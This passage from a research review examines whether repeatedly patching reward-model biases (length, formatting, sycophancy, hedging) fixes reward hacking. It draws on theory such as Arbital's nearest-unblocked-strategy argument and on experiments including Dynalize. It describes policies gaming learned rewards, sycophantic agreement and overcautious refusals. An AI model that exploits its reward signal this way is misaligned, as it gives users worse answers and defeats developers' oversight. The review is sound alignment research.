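With equal weights, the first patch increases the harm when $\rho$ is below about −0.27. With unequal weights, the order matters. If $g = (2, 1)$ and $\rho = -0.5$, the initial harm is 2.25. Patching the stronger bias first lowers the harm to 1.25, while patching the weaker one first raises it to 5.

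So in a linear world with a complete list of biases, the loop ends after $K$ patches with no drift left, though harm may rise along the way. That temporary rise is tolerable if the developer finishes the list before releasing anything. If the list is incomplete, the rise can be permanent. In the example, if nobody has found the second bias, the loop stops after the first patch with a harm of 1.25, which is higher than if the developer had patched nothing.

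Some biases do seem to be negatively correlated. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for model and prompt. When the models instead gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, there was no reliable link with length. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic answers, but the result doesn't show whether this effect would outweigh the penalty's benefit.

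### Where the linear picture breaks down

Real reward models don't have fixed weights on a short list of features. If the score is nonlinear in length, the fitted weight on length depends on which responses the developer audits. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the score includes the term $\phi_1 + \phi_1^2$. On audit responses of average length, the fitted weight is 1, and subtracting it lowers quality by 0.10. With the same method and reward model, but audit responses that are 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the fitted weight is −1.4, so subtracting it adds a bonus for length and raises quality by 0.14.

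A patch may also stop working if the bias is curved. Subtracting a straight line cancels the bias's average slope on the audit set, but the optimized policy moves to a region where the slope is different. The developer may then have to patch the same bias, such as length, again, so fixing $K$ biases can take more than $K$ patches.

Real patches also change the other weights. Only an exact subtraction is guaranteed to leave them alone, and retraining can change all of them at once. Editing the reward model's internals is more controlled, but developers still have to decide how large an edit to make. For each attribute, *BiasReducer* (2026) chooses the edit that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on validation data within a fixed limit. This is a sensible safeguard against damaging the reward model, but it is an audit-side check, so by the insufficiency theorem it can't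 establish that the optimized policy will improve.

### Blocking one route when others are open

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes a more general argument against patching that doesn't depend on linear weights. Each penalty rules out the highest-scoring bad plan that remains, and the next one is usually similar. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is to make people happy. When it plans to give people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalize every known drug, and it starts to look for a new one. After several more patches it behaves well for a while, until it becomes capable enough to think of altering human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

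The formula for the optimal policy shows how this could work in a reward model. Suppose a defect comes in ten variants, each with a reference probability of one in 10,000 and an undeserved bonus of 2, and the developer removes the bonuses one at a time. With $\beta = 0.2$, the share of responses with the defect is:

| Variants patched | Defective responses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 92% |
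| 9 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Nine successful patches achieve less than the tenth does alone. A developer who judged progress by the policy's behavior might reasonably give up halfway.

But the result depends on how hard the policy optimizes. With $\beta = 0.5$, only about 5% of responses have the defect before any patching, and each patch removes roughly a tenth of the problem. A patch broad enough to cover all ten variants would fix the defect in one step at either setting.

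Arbital lists three conditions for the argument: a search can find alternatives, the range of options is too rich to describe completely, and the designers lack an exact test of what they want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a programmer can forbid the center square and check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess fails the third, because checkmate has an exact definition, so a chess program doesn't need endless patches against bad moves. By the same reasoning, the argument is weaker when a program can verify the output, such as the final answer to an arithmetic problem, than when the reward is a learned judgment of helpfulness.

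In a comment on that page, a reader addressed as Paul largely agreed but doubted that sensible people would try to build an AI that maximizes something subject to ad hoc penalties, because such designs look "totally doomed". A length penalty in RLHF is a mild version of that design, but it is less hopeless because the developer controls how far the optimization goes.

Another reply is that patches could generalize. The post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether an AI could learn from enough example restrictions to infer what others people would want, without simply learning to manipulate people. Developers attempt this when they retrain a reward model on corrected pairs and hope that a correction for one wording will carry over to similar ones, but whether it does has to be tested. A reader of the post gave a less encouraging precedent. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's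 program for discovering strategies, repeatedly found a nearby alternative when the rules of a naval wargame were changed to block its earlier strategy.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* traces problems of this kind to two sources. The first is that many goals give an AI a reason to resist interference, so it works around each new safeguard. This has little bearing on a reward model that scores single responses. The second, more relevant source is that human values have many independent parts, so getting one right doesn't fix the rest, and the outcome that scores highest on a simple approximation of them is unlikely to be what people want.

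The page also explains that a patch-resistant problem may still have a solution. In one of its examples, early AI researchers tried to use formal logic to represent facts such as that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there was an earthquake, which also sets off alarms. They had to keep adding special rules for such exceptions until causal models represented the whole pattern compactly. Similarly, if the list of reward-model biases keeps growing, developers may be describing the biases at the wrong level. A single preference for anything that looks thorough, for example, might explain a dozen entries.

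### Updating an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives formal arguments on both sides. In its model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. If optimization converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, because resources spent on it could raise an included attribute instead.

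For example, suppose a content recommender affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, none can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If each starts at 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. Under further conditions, including that the omitted attributes can fall far enough, the loss of total value has no limit.

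This worst case requires optimization to continue indefinitely, which the KL penalty prevents. The theoretical model also concerns attributes missing from the reward, whereas most reward-model biases are features given too much weight. The two problems occur together when a policy sacrifices accuracy to make its responses longer.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person revise the objective as optimization proceeds, which gives the best theoretical case for repeated repair. At each step, the person includes the most sensitive attributes, meaning those that add the most value per unit of resources. If the AI wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between revisions, value rises at every step until the most important attributes are equally sensitive. If the AI can also hold all the omitted attributes constant, and the person always includes the most and least sensitive ones, the process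 converges to the best possible outcome.

These guarantees require conditions that the usual loop of finding and patching biases doesn't meet. The person must know all $L$ attributes and how much each one currently matters, so the objective is incomplete only because the AI can't be given the whole list. A developer who patches biases as they are found doesn't know the whole list. The person must also revise the objective during optimization, before the AI has moved far, but developers often discover a bias only after a full training run. The guarantees also assume that the AI wastes nothing, and without that assumption the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The theory therefore supports frequent, small corrections during training more than it supports patches between complete runs.

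### A standard that no patched reward can meet

One possible standard for a reward model is that it be safe under any amount of optimization. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a reward and the true objective hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They prove that if policies can choose at random among responses, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or rates them all the same.

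Even a reward that ranks every response correctly can fail this test. Suppose responses A, B and C have true qualities of 10, 6 and 0, and reward scores of 10, 4 and 0. A policy that always gives B has an average quality of 6 and an average score of 4. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has an average quality and an average score of 5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the average score but lowers the average quality.

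If a patch raises B's score from 4 to 5.9, the pair is still hackable, because a policy that gives A 59.5% of the time and C otherwise has a score and a quality of 5.95, which is above B's score but below its quality. But switching from B to a higher-scoring policy now loses at most 0.1 in quality, down from as much as 2. Each further patch would reduce the possible loss but leave the pair hackable unless it made B's score exactly right, so unhackability can't measure the progress of a repair loop.

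Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable rewards always exist. In one example, a robot can clean three rooms of equal value. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms is worth more but earns no reward. Adding the bedroom makes the reward unhackable, even though it still omits the third room.

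The bound on harm offers a more useful target, and it is achievable in principle. Suppose that the patched score $r$ is within $\delta$ of true quality $q$ on every response. The optimal policy can't score lower than the reference policy, because staying at the reference was an option and incurred no KL penalty. So

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[q] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r] - \delta \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \delta \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[q] - 2\delta$$

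The harm is at most $2\delta$, however many biases remain. A loop that steadily reduced the largest error would therefore lower this limit on harm, which is the kind of convergence that matters. But $\delta$ must bound the error on every response the policy might reach, not just those in the audit. Lamparth and colleagues cite a proof by Fluri and colleagues that a small average error can't, in general, guarantee good results after optimization.

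*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses a weaker standard from Laidlaw and colleagues. A reward that correlates with the true objective under the reference policy counts as hackable only if optimizing it leads to a worse result than the reference policy. This is the bound on harm with a tolerance of zero. The paper proves that its repaired rewards meet this standard under its assumptions, so the impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues doesn't rule out useful guarantees for repair.

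### Balancing the data instead

Developers could try to balance the preference data against every superficial feature at once, instead of correcting for one bias at a time. Gardner and colleagues argued for a strong version of this in *Competency Problems* (2021). They said that in tasks that require real language understanding, no single word should predict the label by itself. Schwartz and Stanovsky replied in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) that balancing single words isn't enough, and that balancing everything would remove useful information.

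Combinations of features cause the first problem. Suppose that good responses in a dataset have either a list or bold text but not both, while bad responses have both or neither. Half of the responses with lists are good, and so are half of those with bold text, so each feature is balanced. But the two features together predict quality perfectly, and a neural network can learn the combination. Fifty features have 1,225 pairs to balance and about $10^{15}$ combinations of any size.

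Balancing can also discard most of the data. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, a developer can balance length by discarding a third of the pairs in which it wins, which keeps 80% of the dataset. Doing the same for ten independent features with the same imbalance keeps about 11%, and for twenty about 1%. Writing new pairs avoids this loss but costs more.

The second problem would remain even with unlimited data. Quality depends on the text, so if no combination of textual features predicted the winner, a reward model would have nothing left to learn. For features like length, which are partly informative about quality, the problem begins well before that point. Lamparth and colleagues interpret published results on length-balanced data as consistent with overcorrection, although the results would also be consistent with harmful substitution.

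These arguments rule out perfect balance, but a developer only needs to keep harm within a tolerance. Weakening the features that optimization could exploit most is enough for that, and some methods of adding data can weaken many features at once. Lamparth and colleagues describe one by Liu and colleagues, who pair each prompt with responses written for other prompts and label those responses as losers. Good formatting then no longer guarantees a win, because a well-formatted answer to the wrong question loses. The proof that this method removes the influence of features like formatting assumes a causal model of how people form preferences, and the preference data alone can't confirm that model.

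## Controlled experiments with a single patch

When researchers patch one named bias and then measure other properties, the patch usually reduces that bias but often has side effects. These range from negligible to worse than the original bias, depending largely on how much of the feature the patch removes and how much information that feature carried.

### Deleting one direction from a reward model

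Fein and colleagues tested their projection on five reward models: three from the Skywork family, including the Skywork-V2-8B model that Wang and colleagues searched, one from AllenAI, and an older one built on the DeBERTa language model. To study length, they used grade-school math problems, whose correct answers can be short or long. For each problem they collected a correct answer (about 170 words), an incorrect answer (about 180), and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (about 480). The direction they deleted was the average difference in activations between the verbose and short correct answers.

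A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or verbose. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer before and after the patch.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
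| Skywork-V2-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |

DeBERTa has the common bias toward longer answers. It could not distinguish short correct answers from wrong ones. Once the patch removed this bias, its accuracy was near chance on verbose answers too, so its apparent accuracy before the patch had come from the bias.

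The four newer models penalize verbosity, which Fein and colleagues interpret as overcorrection. But the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the verbose versions may have added mistakes, which could also explain the gap. The patch narrowed the gap for all four models, though the improvement for Skywork-V2-8B was not statistically significant.

The direction of a length bias also depends on the text. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard benchmark, all five models gave longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Some of this preference is legitimate, because longer responses are often better. The patch cut DeBERTa's correlation from 0.61 to 0.07. But it raised AllenAI-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44, because undoing that model's penalty on verbose math answers also raised its scores for longer responses elsewhere.

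The bias against expressing uncertainty was easier to fix. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered its chance of beating a plainly stated wrong answer by 22.6 percentage points on average. After the patch, the effect ranged across models from a 3.6-point gain to a 1.8-point drop. The patched models' preference for direct answers also depended somewhat on whether hedging was appropriate. Skywork-V2-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 60% of the time on math questions it answered correctly, compared with 51% on questions it got wrong. Before the patch, both figures were 100%.

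The same patch also changed the scale of the scores. In one of the Skywork models, the average gap between the scores of good and bad responses on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 point. At the same $\beta$, training on the patched scores is roughly four times weaker, and this alone could make a policy show less of every bias.

The patch had mixed results on position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in a list of options. On multiple-choice math questions, the patch reduced the spread of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. It made no significant difference for two of the Skywork models.

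The patch did not reliably fix sycophancy. Fein and colleagues tested for it by adding a user's suggested answer to each question. On questions the reward models could otherwise get right, they favored a wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Deleting the direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to favor correct suggestions on questions they had missed. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on a set of varied reasoning tasks, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, and agreement with correct ones fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. For AllenAI-8B on math questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while agreement with correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

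The likely reason is that the two kinds of agreement look alike inside the reward model. A linear classifier trained to separate them scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier separated long answers from short ones almost perfectly in four of the five models.

Fein and colleagues also count sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles as resistant, because style is entangled with content. The evidence for this is weaker. After they deleted one direction, a classifier could barely detect style in four of the five models, much as with position.

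How much of a direction to delete also differs between models. In another test, the researchers labeled answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and checked whether the label a reward model preferred correlated with its accuracy. Full deletion raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-8B. Half-strength deletion left Skywork-V2-8B at 0.35.

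General accuracy fell only slightly. The length patch lowered the average RewardBench 2 score from 70.1% to 69.3%, and patching length, position and uncertainty together had the same effect. But the formal test for harm was lenient, because it allowed a loss of up to five points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* patches reward models by changing their training data. The researchers took preference pairs in which neither response had a given bias and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the losing response to include it. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary examples. They did this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

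On average, the reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With only 100 human-judged pairs per feature, changes of three to five points could be noise, but the large drops for vagueness and jargon are probably real.

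The reward models' preferences before the patch could explain the two increases. The models favored structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses somewhat less often than people did. The new pairs could only lower these preferences, because the response with the feature was always the rejected one. A patch based on the measured gap with human judgment would have left both features alone.

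Another weakness in the design is that the response chosen for rewriting had already lost to the other one, so a reward model can often rank the new pair correctly on quality without learning anything about the added feature. Pairs that differed only in the feature would give a cleaner signal, though they would also make overcorrection easier.

The researchers used RewardBench to check for off-target effects, and average scores hardly changed. Training on several biases at once reduced the length, jargon and vagueness biases together without lowering RewardBench scores. The researchers describe RewardBench as only a coarse measure of how useful a reward model would be in practice.

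### Switching off ten internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as the presence of markers for bold text. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders to remove formatting bias from six reward models without retraining them. They compared 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and the other plain, and picked the ten features that formatting increased most consistently. They then set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response.

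They tested the result on RM-Bench, which asks reward models to choose between a correct and an incorrect response under three conditions. These are the averages for the six models:

| Which response has the more appealing style | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one ("Easy") | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither ("Normal") | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The incorrect one ("Hard") | 46.2% | 53.5% |

The patch worked as intended, with little loss in performance when style was equal, but it removed only about 30% of the gap between Easy and Hard. Part of the remaining gap may be due to length, which the benchmark also varies.

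Whether the patch raises overall accuracy depends on how often good formatting accompanies good content. The patch lowers accuracy by 5.1 points on Easy and raises it by 7.3 on Hard, so it lowers overall accuracy if comparisons like those in Easy are more than about 1.4 times as common as those in Hard. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that in a sample of the Skywork preference data, when only one response had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. Judged by those annotators' choices, the patch could make a reward model worse. But the annotators may have chosen those responses because they like lists, which is the reason to remove the bias.

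Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit that subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations at each edited layer. In an earlier Skywork reward model, this replaced a bias toward formatting with a stronger bias against it, raising accuracy on Hard from 47.3% to 81.5% but lowering accuracy on Easy from 88.9% to 20.8%.

Sun and colleagues' conclusion that effective debiasing requires sparse features goes too far, since Fein and colleagues got good results with simple directions. The cruder edit is also a weak comparison, because it subtracts the same vector from every response, including those with no formatting to remove.

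A patch that works on one model may not work on a closely related one. Sun and colleagues switched off the features they had found in the Skywork model in another reward model, Tulu. Accuracy on Hard rose by 28.4 points, but accuracy on Easy fell by 37.7, and the overall average dropped from 66.5% to 60.0%. Switching off features chosen for Tulu itself had raised the average to 68.1%.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

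Lamparth and colleagues tested how a patch affects a policy by training policies with and without a length penalty and measuring several properties besides length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using rewards from Skywork-V2-8B. The training method was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four responses per prompt and a limit of 256 tokens per response.

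They set the penalty $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds, making twelve runs. They then compared the trained policies with the starting model:

| | Start | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
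| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Drops a right answer when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On TriviaQA, the policy had to write its own answer to a trivia question and state how likely that answer was to be right. The fifth row shows the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The last row measures sycophancy after a user questions the answer.

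The penalty shortened responses as intended, but at $\lambda=8$ the policy also got far more TriviaQA questions wrong and was slightly more confident in its answers. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have missed these changes and judged the penalty a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, the policy stayed close to the starting model in TriviaQA accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general.

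Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with pressure moving from length to confidence. They explain that hedging takes words and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a penalty on words discourages hedging further. This explanation is plausible, but they did not directly test whether it accounts for the change.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 without the penalty to 0.43 at $\lambda=8$. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for only 0.04. If the small rise in confidence were incidental, the result would count as overcorrection instead, but quality fell in either case.

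The strongest penalty was also severe. Cutting length from 204 to 170 tokens earned the policy 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.52 points that the same reward model gives for invented details. There was little verbosity to correct, since reinforcement learning without a penalty had added only 12 tokens and the 256-token limit prevented much growth. Setting $\lambda$ to 4 brought length back to about where it started, with changes in accuracy and confidence that were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an excessive length penalty than about a well-tuned one.

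The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda=8$ is 0.29 to 0.52, so the four runs probably differed a lot. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the penalized policies refused to answer more often.

In related work, Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three larger policies with a different reward model. The penalized policies still got worse late in training, this time through overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues did not compare these refusals with those of an unpenalized policy, so the penalty may not have caused them.

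### Two published patches under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length patches on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues used. One was the projection, and the other, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts that curve from the scores. For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses and the reward model picked one.

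The curve patch succeeded by its own measure, the correlation between score and length across responses pooled from all prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of this correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two answers to a simple question have 50 and 100 words and both score 0, while two answers to an essay prompt have 400 and 450 words and both score 4. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.0112 points per word. Subtracting this trend from the scores removes the overall correlation between length and score, but it also lowers the longer answer in each pair by 0.56 points more than the shorter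 one, creating a bias toward brevity within each prompt.

The table gives the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval. It also shows how often an automatic judge preferred the patched model's pick to the original's, adjusted for length. A rate of 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After curve | Win rate, curve | After projection | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
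| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

The curve patch reversed the bias in three models and strengthened an existing bias against length in AllenAI-8B. The projection moved all five correlations toward zero and improved four of the five win rates.

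Within-prompt correlation was also an unreliable guide to quality. For AllenAI-8B, the projection nearly eliminated the correlation but produced the worst win rate in the table. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the curve patch produced the strongest correlation in the table, yet the win rate improved. Developers therefore still need to measure quality, even if they have a better measurement of the targeted bias.

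On math problems, where correctness is easy to check, most effects were small. The curve patch changed accuracy by less than one point for four models and lowered it by 3.6 points for AllenAI-8B. The projection raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 3.6 points and changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

This comparison needs some caution because Fein and Lamparth developed the projection and are coauthors on both papers, which report the same experiment. They ran the curve patch at one default setting. Lamparth and colleagues report that in Huang and colleagues' own tests, training policies on the corrected scores raised length-controlled win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. It is also unclear whether the losses come from substitution or overcorrection, because nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses.

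### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 repair methods, which gives some idea of how common such side effects are. For five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting. Studies of another twelve reported better quality after optimization but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. Studies of the remaining thirteen either did not isolate or did not measure the patch's effect on quality. A few studies tracked response length, and one also tracked refusals, but none measured the optimized policy's confidence.

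Five failures and twelve successes don't establish a failure rate. Two of the five count as failures only because of the best-of-N re-test, and some of the twelve successes might also fail if tested the same way. Still, many of the gains are substantial, and missing measurements are not evidence of harm.

Some of the failures came from balancing the training data for length. In Singhal and colleagues' work, balancing changed one reward model's correlation with length from 0.72 to −0.13 and lowered its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Bu and colleagues trained a policy on a length-balanced reward model. A judge preferred the new policy's responses 25% of the time and the unpatched policy's 45% of the time. The new policy's responses averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before any reinforcement learning.

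Bu and colleagues' own method keeps a reward for length on prompts that call for longer answers. It won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. Its responses were 228 tokens long, compared with 261 for the unpatched policy. This is a single run, but it suggests that removing less of a partly informative feature can work better.

Side effects can also appear far from the target. In one surveyed paper, researchers reweighted preference pairs to improve a reward model's results on RM-Bench, and accuracy on one group of safety comparisons fell by 44 points. They traced the loss to the reduced influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer is preferred to a short refusal. As a result, the reward model probably scored refusals of harmless requests too highly.

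### How general the side effects are

Lamparth and colleagues also cite a precedent from computer vision. Image classifiers often rely on shortcuts, features such as the background that happen to predict the right label in the training data. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that training a classifier to ignore one labeled shortcut made it rely more on another, unlabeled one. But its performance still improved on the hardest images, where neither shortcut helped.

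For language models, the direct evidence of substitution after training is narrow. The length-penalty experiment used one reward model, one set of prompts and one 3-billion-parameter policy, far smaller than the models leading companies deploy. The best-of-N tests used an even smaller policy. A larger policy might lose less accuracy under a length penalty because it can fit more into fewer words, or it might find more ways to exploit the reward model. The training run was also short, at 600 steps, and longer training could make side effects worse.

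In many of the worst results, the patch removed much more than the excess. The strongest length penalty did this, as did subtracting whole activation differences and using balanced data that left responses shorter than before training. A smaller penalty, targeting a handful of features and a length reward that depended on the prompt all did less damage. Developers can often avoid this kind of harm by trying several strengths and measuring the quality of an optimized policy at each. Sycophancy is harder to fix, because if the reward model can't distinguish helpful from harmful agreement, a patch of any strength will reduce both.

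## Experiments that repeat the loop

The side effects of a single patch are weak evidence of what happens after ten or twenty. Few experiments repeat the cycle of finding and fixing errors. In most of them, quality improves and then levels off, while new errors keep appearing. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to fixing biases one at a time. It presents Dynalize, a method designed to find and penalize reward-model biases while the policy is still training.

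### How Dynalize works

In each training step, the policy, a 35-billion-parameter language model, writes 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, the loop runs once:

1. A large language model, the proposer, reads 32 recent responses, their reward-model scores and the current list of penalties. It looks for flaws in the responses that scored above average for their prompt, because training reinforces those.
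2. It describes a flaw precisely enough to check on a single response. The flaw must appear in responses to at least two prompts.
3. A further pass discards the candidate if a penalty on the list already covers it. At most one new penalty joins the list.
4. A smaller model, the judge, checks every later response against the whole list.

The policy then trains on

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y),$$

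where $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds flaw $j$ and 0 if not. The reward model itself never changes. A penalty leaves the list when none of the responses sampled in a step trigger it.

Nothing in this loop tests a proposed bias with counterfactual pairs, so some penalties may target flaws that the reward model doesn't actually favor.

Baldo and colleagues ran 200 steps on each of two tasks. In clinical counseling, the policy writes a counselor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model is based on psychologists' preferences. In creative writing, the policy writes short stories, and the reward model is based on readers' preferences.

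### Gains over training on the reward model alone

The table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. MindEval rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100.

| | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counseling, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counseling, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
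| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, average over steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Stories, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and fell. With penalties, the fall from the best checkpoint to the last was smaller, at 0.12 points instead of 0.32 for counseling and 1.6 instead of 4.1 for stories. Some of each fall is probably noise, since the highest of many checkpoint scores is partly due to luck.

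A developer without Dynalize could also stop training at the best checkpoint. Dynalize's late average is only 0.15 points higher than that checkpoint in counseling and 1.9 higher in stories, so early stopping would capture roughly 60% to 70% of the late gain. But the developer would need a trustworthy outside benchmark to know when to stop.

About half of the counseling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. That score rose by 1.14 points, compared with 0.19 for clinical accuracy. Most of the penalties target formulaic style, so we would expect them to improve this score most.

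GLM 5.2 was both the proposer and the benchmark judge, which could have favored Dynalize. But ratings of the same counseling conversations by two other models showed late gains of 0.46 and 0.64, at least as large as the 0.45 from GLM's ratings. The counseling comparison used only one training run per method.

### Which penalties stayed and which went away

Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training almost every story contained the word "galactic". "Okay" also spread under Dynalize until the list of penalties included one that covered it. At the end of training, replies from the unpenalized counseling policy triggered more than four of the listed penalties on average, compared with fewer than two for Dynalize.

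The habits also spread to text that the reward model doesn't explicitly score, such as the reasoning trace that the model writes before its answer. In story training without penalties, the share of traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

The most common flaws in counseling became rarer but never disappeared, so their penalties stayed on the list. These flaws included telling patients what they had realized before the patients said it themselves, asking several questions at once and opening with casual filler. Several rarer flaws found late in the run, such as overuse of em dashes and unprompted reassurance that an exercise wouldn't be a burden, vanished within a few steps and their penalties were retired, but overall the list tended to grow.

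Retiring a penalty this quickly is risky. If the rule checks a full batch of 512 responses, a flaw that appears in 0.1% of responses will be missing from about 60% of batches. Once the penalty is gone, nothing stops the policy from producing the flaw again. This may have happened in the story task, where a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and again, with a new description, at step 45, whereas a regression suite would have kept the original test.

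### Retraining the reward model on the discovered flaws

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether they could use the list of flaws to repair the reward model itself. They paired counseling responses that triggered no penalties with penalized responses to the same prompts, and labeled the unpenalized ones as preferred. They added these roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the model.

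Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained on the new reward model without penalties, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while its reward-model score kept climbing. Running Dynalize on the new model gave better results than using the new model alone, and the proposer found 15 penalties.

This is the most direct evidence so far that patching a list of known biases, even a long one, can leave a reward model exploitable. It is less clear that the policy began exploiting new biases. Baldo and colleagues describe the new penalties as mostly different from the old ones, but about six of the 15 appear from their descriptions to closely match earlier ones. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears under the same name on both lists. The retrained model may still have had some of its old biases, or the proposer may flag such questions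 in any counseling run.

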